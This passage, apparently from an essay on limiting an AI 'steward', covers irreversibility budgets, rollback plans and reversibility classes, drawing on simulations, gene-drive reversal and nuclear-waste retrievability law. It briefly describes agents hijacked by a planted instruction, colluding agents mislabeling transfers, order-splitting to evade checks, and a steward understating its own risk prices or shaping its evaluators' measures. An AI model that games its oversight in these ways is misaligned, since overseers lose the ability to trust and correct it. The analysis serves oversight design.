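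Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that AI systems should have no authority over any decision that would be very hard to reverse, such as using force, issuing binding legal judgments or releasing self-propagating code. They would also keep AI from directly controlling critical resources, such as weapons and large computing clusters, and would limit how fast it can expand its own powers without outside approval. Their proposal would rule out automated courts and probably the gene drive against malaria, however many lives the gene drive might save.

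Shu and Wei present a theorem that these three rules keep the most powerful decision-maker human, but their proof doesn't establish this. They argue that the rules cap the AI's power, but they don't show that the cap is lower than the power of human institutions. Limiting how fast powers grow also doesn't limit how large they become in the long run.

Judging acts one at a time can miss how small risks accumulate. If each of $N$ independent acts has a probability $p$ of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one loss is $1-(1-p)^N$. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per act, a steward that acts 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

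A count at least reflects how many acts have been taken. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a weighted count for military AI agents and calls it an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (reading a database) to 1 (transmitting an order to release a weapon). The agent adds up its scores and pauses for human re-authorization when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, who can also refill the budget. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a shared limit of 25, so the group has to stop before all eight have used their own allowances.

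The remaining budget is also one of six measures in an overall control score, which equals the lowest of the six. When that score falls below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, so a drone that has used more than 40 percent of its budget is restricted long before the formal pause. That caution is sensible, but the irreversibility scale stops at 1, so if a steward used it, executing one prisoner would use as much of the budget as exterminating a species.

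A penalty does not cap irreversible acts, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The penalty can also be too small when an act leaves the agent stuck. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for planners that judge a route by its estimated distance from the goal. If such a planner assumes that the way back is as long as the way out, it treats falling off a cliff as about as easy to undo as to do. The added penalty for an irreversible outcome is then at most three times the length of the plan, even if the agent stays stuck for far longer, so the planner may prefer a risky shortcut to a safe detour. The remedy is a distance measure that distinguishes the two directions, so that the penalty for getting stuck is the length of the whole remaining episode.

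### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler start with a company that has 50 purchasing agents. Each one buys for a single product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent a good reason to buy at once. Each order passes its own check, but together the agents commit the company to more than $1 million in purchases that nobody approved as a whole.

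The proposed remedy is a layer of trusted software, called the runtime, between the agents and the outside world. It handles each act in five steps.

1. **Classify the act.** The runtime works out what kind of act it is from evidence such as the tool and the address that the agent is using. It doesn't accept the agent's own label. If it can't identify the act, it uses the most expensive class that fits.
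2. **Price it.** A separate pricing service estimates the act's residual loss $L$ over a set period. The charge $c$ is a high quantile of that loss, so that $\Pr(L \le c) = 0.95$, for example. Only one act in twenty should then turn out worse than its charge.
3. **Reserve the charge before acting.** Every agent belongs to a workflow, and every workflow belongs to a "tenant", here the company. Each level has its own ledger and its own budget $B$. The act goes ahead only if, in every ledger, $\text{reserved} + \text{committed} + c \le B$. The runtime reserves the charge in all the ledgers at once, so two agents can't spend the same allowance.
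4. **Confirm or cancel.** If the act goes through, the reservation becomes a committed charge. If the agent cancels, or somebody successfully compensates for the effect, the runtime refunds it.
5. **Record exceptions separately.** A human authority can approve an act that doesn't fit, but this doesn't raise $B$. The authority creates a separate, audited allowance and charges the act to that, so the books distinguish risks that people chose to take from risks that slipped through.

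The runtime also becomes stricter as the budget runs down. It can require a higher confidence level, hold requests for batch approval or, in the extreme, freeze all external actions.

What the ledger guarantees is narrow: the *charges* never exceed the budget. Actual losses stay within the budget only if the prices are right.

### The purchasing simulation

The simulated company tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss over a trading day of 1,000 time steps, and sets its budget at that amount. A typical order is worth about $15,000. On average the company can recover 75 percent of an order's value, but in one case in twenty it loses more than 52 percent. The charge against the budget is therefore $0.52 for every dollar of purchases.

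In normal conditions, each agent has a 0.05 percent chance of proposing a purchase at each step. During the price alert, which lasts 50 steps, the chance rises to 5 percent. That gives about 24 proposals across all the normal steps and 125 during the alert.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran this 300 times. With individual checks only, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average, or about $600,000 of loss. With the shared budget it never did. (That isn't proof that it couldn't: 300 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.3 percent.) Losses under the shared budget averaged about 0.48 of the tolerance, which follows from the prices:

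$$\frac{\$250{,}000}{0.52} \approx \$481{,}000 \qquad \$481{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx \$120{,}000 \qquad \frac{\$120{,}000}{\$250{,}000} = 0.48$$

The budget allows about $481,000 of purchases, and on average the company loses a quarter of that. More than half the tolerance goes unused because each order is charged as if it will go badly, but over about 30 orders good and bad outcomes mostly cancel out.

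The gap widens as the fleet grows. Individual checks were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Under the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance throughout. The factor of 48 is partly due to the set-up, which kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the fleet grew, although a company with 1,000 buyers could presumably absorb more. But a fixed tolerance may be more realistic for a steward, since the world can't absorb more permanent losses just because the steward runs more copies of itself.

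In one test, an attacker broke a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual checks. With those checks alone, the whole transfer got through, and total losses rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through only $459,000 however finely the attacker split the transfer, because half an order uses half as much of the budget. But that was about 95 percent of what the budget can admit, so the attack left almost nothing for legitimate work. Limiting each agent to 5 percent of the budget reduced the amount the attacker got through to $200,000.

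A circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, would be a poor substitute for a check made in advance, because a steward's worst effects could take years to show up. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were reported instantly, but at 2.2 times when reports arrived 50 steps late.

The budget admitted all the routine orders before the alert but only 14 percent of those during it. Once the budget ran out, routine orders also stopped until the next refill. A human authority that could approve 50 extra orders per period restored 93 percent of that later work but added $75,000 in recorded exposure. When one workflow went rogue, giving each workflow its own budget raised the share of work that a legitimate one could complete from 48 to 89 percent.

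The simulation does not value the refused orders. Buying before a price rise was sensible for each agent, so some refusals were probably expensive. A bigger budget would admit more orders, but with a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33 percent of runs. By the same arithmetic, average losses at that budget are about 0.96 of the tolerance, so a run with slightly bad luck exceeds it.

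### When the prices are wrong

At half the correct price, the fleet overspent in 32 percent of runs, and the overspending did not show in the ledger. At four times the correct price, the agents completed only 5 percent, by value, of the purchases they proposed. That would be a very bad result for the company, but the company would notice it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that prices should err on the high side.

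Classifying acts correctly also matters a lot. When nothing went wrong, weighting acts by type let the fleet do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the face value of orders did, but only 1.2 times as much when the types were similar. When colluding agents got final transfers recorded as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and 77 percent of runs went over budget.

Losses that share a common cause are a harder problem. In a further test, the price alert also made recovery harder, so that the company recovered 25 percent of an order's value instead of 75. The ledger still added up charges as if each order's outcome were independent, and actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs. Raising the charge for each order during the alert fixed this only if the runtime detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 percent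 of runs, and with a delay of ten steps the detector was useless.

The actions of different AI agents seem to commonly share a cause. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records from τ-bench and AgentDojo, two public tests of tool-using agents, and found that the outside act an agent took depended mainly on its task, not on which agent it was. A single malicious instruction planted in a shared resource, such as a document, led an average of 84 percent of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside act. Copies of one steward could act at least as similarly.

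The quantile can also mislead. Suppose an act has a 4 percent chance of costing $100 million and otherwise costs nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so it uses none of the budget. Two such acts, if independent, have a 7.8 percent chance of costing at least $100 million, so their combined 95th-percentile loss is $100 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this defect and mention an alternative called expected shortfall, which averages over the worst cases. Over the worst 5 percent of cases, one of these acts has an average loss of $80 million. A quantile looks like the wrong choice for a steward, whose most worrying acts are those with a small chance of catastrophe.

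### Who sets the price of a steward's acts

All this evidence comes from simulated purchases with prices the researchers constructed. They did not test the budget in a working system, let alone a government, so its value for a steward is an inference.

The company has two advantages that a steward's overseers would lack. It soon learns how much of an order it can recover and can correct its prices, whereas the losses from a gene drive might take decades to emerge. Its staff also understand what a purchase is. Rost argues that a superintelligent governor may be the only party able to judge whether a measure still tracks what people care about, and that it could anticipate and shape the measures used to assess it. Overseers would then have to rely on the governor to judge the measures they use to check it.

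Bank regulation offers a warning against letting the steward decide how much of the budget each of its acts uses. Regulators have let many banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied loans in Germany and found that banks systematically understated their risks, especially the banks that gained most by it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, found that after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. The understatement was especially large when the whole financial system was under strain.

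A steward might behave the same way. When its budget was nearly gone or during a crisis, it would have the most to gain from counting an act as a small use of that budget. Unlike a bank, which wants profit, a well-designed steward might have no wish to cheat. But even an honest steward that was eager to finish its work could convince itself that an act should use little of the budget.

It is probably safest for people to set high default prices for whole classes of acts and require the steward to produce evidence for any discount. But high prices would limit how much the steward could do. At four times the right price, the purchasing agents got hardly anything done. People could also ask a second AI system to check the prices, but that only helps if it doesn't share the steward's mistakes or interests. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check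 one another, but leaves the idea for separate treatment.

The pricing rule would need two changes. First, it would have to count losses well past the end of the mandate, or the price of an act in year ten would leave out damage that first appears in year eleven. Second, prices should assume that the steward will not be there to help with repairs. Otherwise its departure, like the price alert in the simulation, would make recovery harder for everything at once.

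### Losses that money does not measure

Money is a natural unit for supplier orders. For other losses, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a charge with several parts, such as money, lost data, service outages and legal exposure, each with its own limit. A steward could have separate accounts for species and languages, so that it couldn't offset the loss of a language with an economic gain. Each account still needs a unit, and counting languages treats them all as equal. Every extra account with its own allowance also increases the total loss that the rules permit.

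Relative reachability could be a unit if anyone could calculate it. Another candidate is the cost of undoing an act. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines this for actions with several possible outcomes. An action is strongly reversible within a budget $k$ if there is a procedure that undoes whichever outcome occurs, at a worst-case cost of at most $k$. If no such procedure exists, the agent can refer the decision to a human. This is a good way to sort acts, but it can't rank the worst ones. An extinct species can't be brought back at any finite cost, so every extinction has the same infinite cost.

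The unit could also be a probability. Space agencies took this approach for decades, and it is probably the closest real precedent for an irreversibility budget that doesn't use money. They worried that a spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars that might multiply there and ruin the search for native life. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed that the probability of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration should not exceed 1 in 1,000. According to *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (Sterns, 1999), each spacefaring nation received a share of this probability and divided it among its missions, and any departure from the policy counted as a specific exception. This system was something like the nested ledgers and recorded exceptions proposed for AI agents.

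Scientists could not reliably estimate how much of the budget each mission would use. They multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chances of surviving the trip, reaching the surface, escaping from the craft and growing on the planet. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reports that estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. A 1978 committee "reluctantly" recommended a value below 1 in 10 billion for one part of Mars and 1 in 10 million for the polar caps. If one mission had the entire budget and every other probability were 1, it could carry ten million microbes under the first value but only ten thousand under the second.

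Revising the risk estimates could also remove a precaution while the limit stayed in place. Sterns notes that under the 1978 estimates, spacecraft exploring Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune no longer needed any decontamination. In 1984 COSPAR stopped basing its policy on the probability budget and adopted categories with fixed requirements for each type of mission and destination.

This was a favorable case for a budget because there was one well-defined loss, only a few parties could cause it, and they were not trying to deceive anybody. Even so, the participants couldn't agree on the price. A steward's budget would cover many kinds of loss, and the steward would understand the prices better than the people who set them.

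### Acts that no budget should cover

COSPAR's categories suggest deciding by type of act when nobody can estimate how much of the budget an act should use. The rules could forbid the steward some types altogether.

A list of prohibited acts is still needed alongside a hard cap, because a prohibition doesn't depend on a correct estimate of how much of the budget an act should use. A correct estimate for launching self-copying probes would be far above any budget, so the cap would block the launch. But a steward that wanted to launch them might find a respectable argument for a low estimate. And if acts are counted at their 95th-percentile harm, an otherwise harmless act with a 4 percent chance of disaster uses none of the budget.

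A reasonable test is whether an act's worst plausible outcome exceeds the whole budget and nobody could stop the act once it began. The probes meet both conditions, and so does publishing a technology that makes mass killing easy, but automated courts with an off switch do not. The gene drive is a hard case because people would disagree about its worst plausible outcome.

The prohibition would apply only to the steward, so a legislature could still decide to send the probes. Leaving the decision to a legislature may offer less protection than it seems to. Shu and Wei warn that once people mainly review what machines propose, they may remain responsible on paper while having little real part in the decision. A legislature that launched the probes on the steward's recommendation would be an example. Some acts may also be dangerous to postpone, so a list of prohibited acts would have to allow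 for emergencies.

### Spending at the end of the term

A budget that expires gives its holder a reason to use it up. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week of the rest of the year. The 2013 version of the study, which covered $130 billion of information technology projects, found that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a below-average quality score. Liebman and Mahoney's explanation is that agencies hold money back in case something urgent comes up, and if nothing does, they spend it on whatever is available.

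A cautious steward would have the same reason to hold back part of its budget. If it reached its last month with 40 points left and a few projects it thought slightly worthwhile, it might carry them all out, even though the permanent losses would fall on people who could no longer ask it for help. A steward that placed no value on using its budget wouldn't do this, but it isn't safe to assume that of a steward with a mandate to fulfill by a deadline.

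Letting federal agencies carry unspent money into the next year seems to work. The one agency that could do this for technology projects had no year-end spike in spending and no drop in quality. For a steward, carryover would only move the rush to use up the budget to the end of the term, when nothing can carry over. It would also let the steward save ten annual allowances for one enormous act.

Brazil's Fiscal Responsibility Law (2000) has a rule aimed at this problem. In the last eight months of their term, heads of government branches may not take on spending commitments that they can't fully pay off before leaving, unless they leave enough money to cover the rest. The law also bans short-term borrowing against future revenue in the last year of a president's, governor's or mayor's term. A similar rule might bar a steward, in its last two years, from starting anything that people couldn't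 finish undoing before the handover, unless it leaves them the money, staff and instructions to do so. The budget could also shrink toward zero as the term runs out. Either rule would encourage the steward to take irreversible actions earlier in its term, so annual limits would still be necessary.

Refilling the budget raises a similar problem. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a campaign of purchases spread over three budget periods and found that refilling the budget each period let 72 percent of the campaign through. They also tried a single ledger for the whole campaign, limited to 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either shut down work or made no difference. Planetary protection rules have also moved toward refills. COSPAR's limit once covered exploration over a fixed period, 1968 to 1988, whereas the National Research Council describes time limits that restart with each mission.

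Refilling the budget each year makes sense for a company, whose new revenue can absorb new losses. It makes much less sense for permanent losses, such as the death of a language, because they carry over from year to year. A steward with 100 points a year can cause 1,000 points of permanent loss in a ten-year term, and 3,000 if people renew its term twice. Annual refills would suit the leaders MacAskill describes, who only ever needed to secure their next period in power.

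The alternative is to keep one ledger of permanent losses across all renewals and pass it on to any AI system that replaces the steward. Otherwise, a steward could split a large loss between terms, much as the attacker split the $1.5 million transfer. A long-serving steward would eventually use up its budget and could then perform only reversible acts. People could still approve particular irreversible acts as recorded exceptions. A legislature would then at least have to vote on a specific loss rather than a new allowance.

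## Requiring a plan to undo each act

How much of a reversibility budget an act uses depends on repairs that nobody has carried out yet, so a steward could use less of the budget by promising repairs that turn out not to work. Requiring a rollback plan partly addresses this problem, provided that somebody other than the steward can follow the plan.

### Stopping, restoring and compensating

Suppose a legislature switches off the automated courts and police that a steward built. This is cessation, which ends an act without removing its effects. The machines make no new arrests, but everyone they convicted is still in prison, and nobody is patrolling the streets. Exact restoration would bring back the earlier state in every respect that matters, with human judges hearing cases and human officers on patrol. Where restoration is impossible, as with the years a wrongly convicted person spent in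 prison, the legislature can only offer compensation.

An act can keep having effects after the steward stops doing it. If a steward stops releasing gene-drive mosquitoes, the ones already released keep passing on the drive. Software has the same problem. Databases have a command that cancels pending changes, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that AI agents use to edit a database and found that it made each change final before reporting back, when it was too late to cancel it.

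Compensation as a formal idea comes from database theory of the 1980s, which dealt with long jobs by pairing each step with another step that makes up for it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply it to AI agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They work out what it costs to accommodate the new instructions after an action that conflicts with them:

- If the action only read something, the cost is zero.
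- If it has an exact inverse, the cost is that of carrying out the inverse, which is usually small.
- If somebody can only compensate for it, there is a cost that no planning can avoid.
- If nobody can even compensate for it, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that these costs depend on the action, not on the planner's skill, since no planner can unsend a delivered email. Their proof follows directly from the definitions of the four kinds of action, so it is more a careful restatement than a discovery. But it does show that even a brilliant steward couldn't always undo its actions later. A steward might invent a new repair, which would move the act to a different class, but a plan shouldn't count on a repair that doesn't exist yet.

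Changing the actions can reduce the burden. Zhai and colleagues suggest building cancellation into tools, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late. A steward that wanted to automate the courts could start with one district and keep the human judges on salary until the legislature had seen the results.

### What an adequate plan contains

For the automated courts, a plan would need at least six things.

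- **A record of the earlier state.** This means the procedures, case files and staffing of the human courts, copied before the change and kept where the steward can't alter them.
- **Means and authority.** Somebody needs the money, buildings and training materials to reopen the courts, and the legal power to use them without the steward's consent.
- **A deadline.** The plan should state how long restoration takes and the last date on which anyone could start it.
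- **A worst-case cost.** An average cost is not enough, because the legislature has to know whether it could afford a restoration that goes badly.
- **A rehearsal.** One district could go back to human judges for a few months with the steward's systems disconnected.
- **A named party other than the steward.** A justice ministry could fill this role after the steward has gone, if it keeps enough trained staff.

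The date by which the legislature must decide to undo an act is easy to confuse with the date by which the undoing must be finished. If retraining judges takes four years and the last people able to teach them will retire in twelve, the legislature has to decide within eight.

The nearest tests of such a requirement involve software agents.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, sort each action an agent can take into one of five classes, according to what recovery would require. They suggest a rule for each class about when the agent may act by itself.

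| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
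| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

Exact restoration requires three conditions: (1) a full record of the earlier state exists, (2) whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and (3) no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that lists every change may meet only the first condition.

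The third condition is strict, and researchers disagree about how to treat acts that fail it. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter reading is clearly right for a steward that publishes a dual-use technology, because readers can't forget what they have learned.

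Two of the default rules would suit a steward. The system puts any action it doesn't recognize into R4. If an action counts as restorable only because of a backup, the system must confirm the backup before the agent acts, or the action returns to its harsher class.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted class labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled only 31 (15 percent) restorable and 115 (57 percent) irreversible. Such judgments are hard to make. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools in the whole sample restorable.

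The match rate of 75 out of 148 is weak evidence in either direction. Sufi is a coauthor, not an independent reviewer, and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the match rate is not an estimate of accuracy and does not prove the classes invalid. Some of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as who might have observed a change and who could carry out the recovery. Anyone classifying a steward's acts would first have to settle the same questions for acts much more complicated than a file edit.

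An action's name doesn't determine its class either. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and then reopened them. Unsaved text in a plain text box returned in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a more elaborate kind of text editor was lost in all three browsers.

### The later-writer problem

Restoring an earlier state can erase work others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a text file after saving a copy, and then in some cases making a further edit on behalf of a colleague. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since that edit, and merging. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

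| Colleague's later edit | Put back the copy | Put back only if untouched | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

Each result held for all four versions of the text. Where the table shows the file left as it is, the agent's edit also remains, and a person has to decide what to do.

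In Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files, an undo could remove the wrong version. The usual way to undo an agent's latest saved version is to go back by one. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, this removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

In SQLite, a common database program, the agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's act but also destroyed the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a comparison of the two states would have suggested a perfect restoration. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

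A conditional undo did better. It changed a value back only if it was still the value the agent had written. This worked when somebody had edited a different row, and made no change when somebody had edited the same row.

Some documented undo procedures also left small differences even when nobody else had intervened. Undoing a saved version in Git during a merge lost the markers that recorded the merge. Deleting one type of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. These results show that a written undo procedure can fail in ordinary conditions its author didn't consider. They don't show how often recovery fails in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to test particular claims and never had two parties writing at the same time.

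Whole populations would build on a steward's acts before anyone tried to undo them. Suppose the steward redraws a country's land register in its second year, and a later legislature wants the old one back. Restoring the saved copy would take homes from people who bought them in good faith. The legislature could instead merge the two registers, returning every plot that hasn't been sold since to its original owner and sending the rest to a tribunal. If 5 percent of plots change hands each year, the tribunal would get 5 percent of them after one year and about a third after eight. A rollback plan should therefore show how the cost of undoing the act rises over time. At some point the legislature may reasonably prefer to compensate the original owners and keep the new register.

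How far back to go is a separate decision. Zhai and colleagues' rule is to return to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed, and to keep everything earlier. In tests with language-model agents on simulated tasks such as travel booking, this worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Likewise, a legislature that disliked one of a steward's acts would not need to undo everything the steward did that term.

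### A possible way back and a guaranteed one

A plan can describe a way to undo an act that takes few resources but works only if things go well. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* distinguishes this from a guarantee. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has some route back that might succeed, whereas strong reversibility requires a procedure that is sure to work.

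The paper's example is a shopping agent that orders the item in its cart and then needs to get back to the state it was in before the order. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, but returning a shipped item carries a penalty of 10.

- If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again, for a total of 3.
- If it has shipped, the agent returns it, searches and adds it again, for a total of 12.

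The weak cost is therefore 12. But adding the item can fail if it has sold out, and then the agent must search and try again. If every attempt has some chance of working, the agent will get back eventually, so the order is also strongly reversible. Its worst-case cost is unlimited, however, because there is no limit on how many attempts it could take.

Tests on a standard set of 1,871 actions from planning problems found a possible way to undo 900 of them. Only 383 of these had a limit on the worst-case cost of undoing them. For another 506, the search found a guaranteed way to undo the action but no such limit, although 504 of those came from a single planning problem, so the proportion may not mean much. The tests left 813 actions unclassified.

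A steward's plan to undo an act should set a cap on the worst-case cost. A plan to keep reintroducing a species until a population survives has no such cap, because the attempts may fail repeatedly, and a legislature with four years and a fixed budget can't rely on it. If a steward can offer only a weak guarantee like this, the reversibility budget should count the act as though the attempt to undo it will fail.

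### Reversal drives

The gene drive against malaria mosquitoes already has a proposed method of reversal. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) describes how to build a drive with Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a guide molecule directs it. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell then repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome.

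A reversal drive, released after the first drive, would use the same mechanism to overwrite it. If necessary, a third drive could restore the original DNA sequence, except that the Cas9 gene and the guides would remain. Esvelt and colleagues also warn that a reversal drive would not necessarily undo ecological changes that had happened in the meantime.

*Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) modeled ways to counter a gene drive after its release. One set of simulations released a drive that was lethal to mosquitoes with two copies of it, then introduced various countermeasures eight generations later, when the drive had passed a frequency of 20 percent.

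One was a reversal drive that has no Cas9 of its own and uses the first drive's. It often failed to eliminate the first drive. Instead, the two drives and the original gene coexisted, each with an advantage over one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Releasing as many insects as were already in the population held the first drive at a roughly steady level. Releasing a tenth as many let it spread further at first, but then pushed it close to zero, where it might die out by chance.

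An "immunizing" reversal drive carries its own Cas9 and overwrites both the first drive and the original gene. It eliminated the first drive after either size of release, but it doesn't bring back the original mosquito, because Cas9 and the replacement gene stay in the population. The other countermeasure might bring back the original mosquito but might not remove the first drive. These predictions come from a simple model of one randomly mating population, and wild mosquitoes spread over a continent could behave differently.

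The laboratory results are closer to stopping a gene drive than to undoing it. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* reports that one neutralizing element disabled a drive over several generations of caged insects, but left the drive's DNA in place and added more of its own. *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* describes experiments with mosquitoes that make a protein that blocks Cas9. Releasing them stopped a drive from spreading and saved the caged population from collapse.

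*Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* recounts that the populations in the cages without that protein crashed after six generations. Once a population is gone, a countermeasure can no longer spread through it. A drive would spread more slowly in the wild, where Esvelt and colleagues expect it to need several dozen generations to reach a whole population. Malaria mosquitoes can produce roughly a dozen generations a year, so that could still happen well within a ten-year mandate. Esvelt and colleagues also expect that building a working drive in a new species would take months to years. A steward's rollback plan would therefore need a countermeasure already bred and tested in cages before the first release, and a second team able to release it.

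This case also has a later-writer problem. Ten years after malaria disappears, families may have settled in valleys that people used to avoid, and their children will have grown up without any immunity. Bringing back the original mosquito could bring back the disease, so a legislature might have good reasons never to use a reversal drive, even one that works.

### Buried waste that must stay retrievable

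France has written the ability to undo into law for Cigéo, a planned store for about 83,000 cubic meters of highly radioactive waste, 500 meters under the village of Bure and its surroundings. The final text of the 2016 law, Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016), defines reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to continue with the store or to reconsider earlier choices. It requires the following:

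- The store must remain reversible for at least 100 years.
- It must begin with a pilot phase in which every package stays easy to retrieve and the operator tests retrieval.
- Reviews of reversibility must take place at least every five years.
- Only a new act of parliament can authorize final closure.

The safety regulator can license full operation only if reversibility is guaranteed. But the requirement that retrieval be easy applies only to the pilot phase. After that, retrieval must still be possible, but the methods and period only have to fit the plans for operating and closing the store, which is a much looser requirement.

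So far there has been little to demonstrate. ASNR, the safety regulator, found in its November 2025 *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* that the safety case was mature enough for this stage, and noted that tests during the pilot phase must still strengthen the case for reversibility. A public inquiry commission endorsed the project in September 2026, but the government still had to decide whether to authorize it, according to Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026). Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l'autorisation de création* (2026) reports that the commission also wanted parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews. Andra, the national waste agency, is still assembling its first demonstration cell for intermediate-level waste in an underground laboratory, according to its *Cigéo* page. The first real package should go underground in about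 2050, so the first retrieval of real waste will come at least 34 years after the law that requires it.

Nobody can say when retrieving the waste will stop being practical. Members of the French parliament's technology assessment office, in a 2026 report published by the Sénat, expect retrieval to become harder and more expensive as the store ages. Retrieval would also expose workers to radiation and risk dropped packages, fires and explosions. The store may operate for up to 150 years, but the law requires reversibility for only 100. Members of an earlier parliamentary inquiry were more pessimistic, writing in passages reposted as Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire* that reversibility seemed possible only during the first decades of operation. Soulier Avocats' *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution* describes how opponents argued before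 France's Constitutional Council that a 100-year guarantee does too little for later generations.

Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025) sets out what a working group of local information committees from French nuclear sites expects in order to check the promise that waste can be retrieved from the Cigéo store. The group wants to know the cost of retrieving a package from each position in the store, and it wants test criteria fixed early so that successive reviews can be compared. It asks for outside experts to check whether the test results are representative, and for a plain statement of what nobody can reverse any longer. It also asks where retrieved waste would go if Cigéo could no longer take it back. Plans tend to leave out that last item, and a steward's plan should include it. Reopening the human courts, for example, requires somewhere to send the cases that the automated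 courts had not finished.

The most useful French rule for a steward's mandate is probably that parliament must vote before the operator can seal the store, even after the minimum period has run out. A mandate could similarly require a vote before the steward dismissed the last human judges or let a stock of countermeasure mosquitoes die out. The drawback is that somebody has to keep maintaining whatever stays open. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned the store while it was still operating, including whether they could close it early to limit the danger.

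## Requiring that earlier options can be restored

A rollback plan covers a single act. A steward could file a sound plan for every act of its term and still leave people with far fewer choices than before, because one act can make the plan for another unworkable. For example, the plan for reopening the human courts might rely on law schools that the steward has since closed. The duty to preserve options covers the whole term and requires that, when the mandate ends, people can restore the set of options they had before it began. At least four different rules fit that description.

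### Four versions of the duty

For simplicity, a future here is the state the world ends up in. $F_0$ is the pre-mandate option set, and $F_1$ is the set of futures people can bring about when the term ends, without the steward's help. $N$ is the set they could have brought about on that date if there had never been a steward. $s_0$ is the state of the world at the start, and $V$ gives a value to a whole set of options. As with irreversible acts, drafters would have to say which people they mean, how long those people have, and what resources they can use.

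- **Return.** People can bring the world back to its earlier state: $s_0 \in F_1$.
- **Earlier options.** People still have every option they had at the start: $F_0 \subseteq F_1$.
- **No-steward options.** People have every option they would have had without a steward: $N \subseteq F_1$.
- **Equal value.** People's options are worth at least as much overall as they were at the start: $V(F_1) \ge V(F_0)$.

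The symbol $\in$ means "is one of", and $\subseteq$ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The baseline is inaction throughout for the no-steward rule and the starting state for the other three.

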